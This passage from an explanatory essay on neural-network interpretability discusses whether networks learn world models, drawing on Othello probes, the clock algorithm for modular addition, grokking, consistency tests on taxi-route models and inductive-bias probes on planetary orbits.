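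The two sides of this dispute are partly answering different questions. A network can represent the board accurately and still compute it piece by piece. This network could hardly replay the game one move at a time, because it has only eight layers and, as Nanda and colleagues note, replaying would take about one layer per move. On a board of fixed size, a long enough list of local patterns gives the same answers as the general rule, just as "at least two a's" is equivalent to the hidden rule on three-letter strings.

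This network's list seems to be incomplete. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58, even though its top choice is almost always legal.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned similar board features. They consider this much stronger evidence that such models learn the board. The similarity makes these features less likely to be a quirk of one network, but it is weak evidence about whether any of the models computes the board by a general rule.

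### A network whose algorithm researchers could read

Researchers have made the most progress with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. In the best-known case, summarised in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a small one-layer network learned to add this way with 113 numbers, which can be paired in 12,769 ways.

The network turns each number into an angle on a circle. On the 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network never receives angles, but it can produce their sines and cosines and combine them with a school identity:

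cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers, and w sets how far around the circle each step goes. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct answer.

One circle isn't enough in practice. If each step is 1/113 of a turn, the right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.998. Adding the scores from circles with different step sizes makes the right answer stand out, because different wrong answers score high on each circle. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the trained networks used three to eight step sizes, and researchers confirmed the account by removing parts of the network. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same method in another type of network and showed, by editing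 the weights, that the network's accuracy depended on those step sizes.

Following the calculation from input to output comes much closer to identifying the rule than a probe does, because the researchers can see that the calculation gives the right answer for every pair, including pairs that never appeared in training.

Looking inside the network can also explain a sudden jump in its score. The network first memorises its training sums and fails on new ones, then much later gets the new ones right, which researchers call grokking. *A Toy Model of Universality* reports that the general method forms smoothly alongside the memorised answers, and that the score on new sums jumps only when the network removes those memorised answers. An experimenter who saw only the score would think the network learned the method later than it did.

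*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Its researchers trained networks on sums with many wrong labels, and some networks got only 0.40% of answers right. The researchers then extracted the angles from these networks' weights and used them to build idealised networks, which got 95.8% right. Much of the rule was evidently present in the original networks, even though their behaviour showed no sign of it. But some of the improvement came from the clean design that the researchers supplied.

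Rival explanations remain a problem even here. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* notes that different training settings can lead to a "pizza" mechanism instead of the "clock", and that one network can contain both. Some researchers proposed that networks learn to combine permutations by a generalised version of the clock method, but others examined networks trained under identical conditions and found a different method.

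Such successes have so far been limited to easy cases, in which the researchers knew the rule and the relevant mathematics, could check every possible input, and studied a network that did only one task. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls the task "highly restricted" compared with natural language. A language model does many things with the same weights, and the experimenter often doesn't know which calculation to look for.

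### Different histories, same situation

Another approach is to check whether the network's outputs are consistent with each other, without examining its internals. If two sequences of moves lead to the same Othello board, the same moves are legal afterwards. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this into two tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same situation and checks that the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different situations and checks that the network correctly identifies the continuations that are possible after one but not the other.

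Researchers need such tests because legal moves are weak evidence that an agent has learned the rules. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of situations.

In their main example, the researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections. The rides followed either shortest routes or random walks.

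| | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | 100% | 100% |
| Probe reads the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression test | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction test (share of real differences found) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, random detour at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path 97% of the time, and a probe could usually identify its current location. But it usually failed to treat two routes to the same place alike, and a few forced detours were enough to disrupt its navigation.

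The compression test is very strict, however. It samples 30 continuations and fails the network if even one turn is acceptable after one history and not after the other. If the continuations averaged 50 turns and each turn independently had a 99.8% chance of being consistent, the network would pass only about 5% of the time. A low score therefore shows that the network is inconsistent on some turns, but those turns may be rare. The random-walk network passed every time when the test checked only one turn ahead.

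The researchers also tested Li and colleagues' two Othello networks, and one passed. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and kept producing legal games when they replaced half its moves with other legal ones. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, and its share of fully legal games fell from 100% to 66% when they replaced 1% of its moves. A nonlinear probe had read over 90% of the squares correctly from that second network, so a readable board can be weak evidence of how a network will behave.

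### What a network learns next

A network that organises its inputs by the hidden rule should also use that rule to generalise when it learns new tasks. Suppose an experimenter trains a copy of the string agent to answer "red" to aab and "blue" to abb, then tests it on baa. If the agent sorts strings by their lead, it should answer "red", because aab and baa have the same lead. Sorting by first letter would give it no basis for linking baa to aab.

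Vafa and colleagues (2025) call this an inductive-bias probe. For Othello, they gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a copy of the network on 100 examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels, then measured how often the copies gave the same answer for the same board and different answers for different boards. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The table gives the results for one type of network, along with its accuracy on a more natural new task, saying which colour has more discs.

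| | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers | Which colour has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier Othello training | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
| Trained to predict moves | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |

The trained network's top predictions were legal 99.9% of the time, but on the first two measures it did no better than a network not trained on Othello. The trained network was especially likely to confuse boards with the same legal moves. It could have learned to track only the set of legal moves instead of the full board, since that set is all it needs to predict the next move.

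The last column makes this result less damning, because it shows that learning to predict moves helped a great deal with a new question about the board. Random labels are also an odd test. A network that represents the board square by square will tend to give similar boards similar labels, which lowers its score on the second measure.

Vafa and colleagues' planetary experiment has a stronger control. After training on 10 million simulated solar systems, the network predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, but in one of five samples the law that best fitted its answers about forces was

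F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

where m₁ is one of the masses, so the distance between planet and sun played no part. A simple method that received the true masses and distances recovered Newton's law from the same amount of data in all five samples. The data were therefore sufficient for a learner that already had the right quantities, though the network had the harder job of extracting them from the orbits.

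Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, which showed that the network had learned this imperfectly. Without accurate positions, a network can't work out distances or forces.

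The evidence that networks learn forces from a short past and ellipses from a long one comes from networks given continuous coordinates. When a network received two past positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. When it received a hundred, they recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. The network given a hundred positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so better predictions didn't indicate that a network had learned the force better.

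These results only partly answer the 2025 paper, because they rest on probes and a simpler set of orbits. In those orbits, the force depends only on the planet's current position, so a flexible enough probe could calculate it from the input alone. The 0.999 result shows that the network represents the force in a form a linear probe can read. To show that the network uses this representation, the researchers would have to change it and check that the predicted orbit changes to match.
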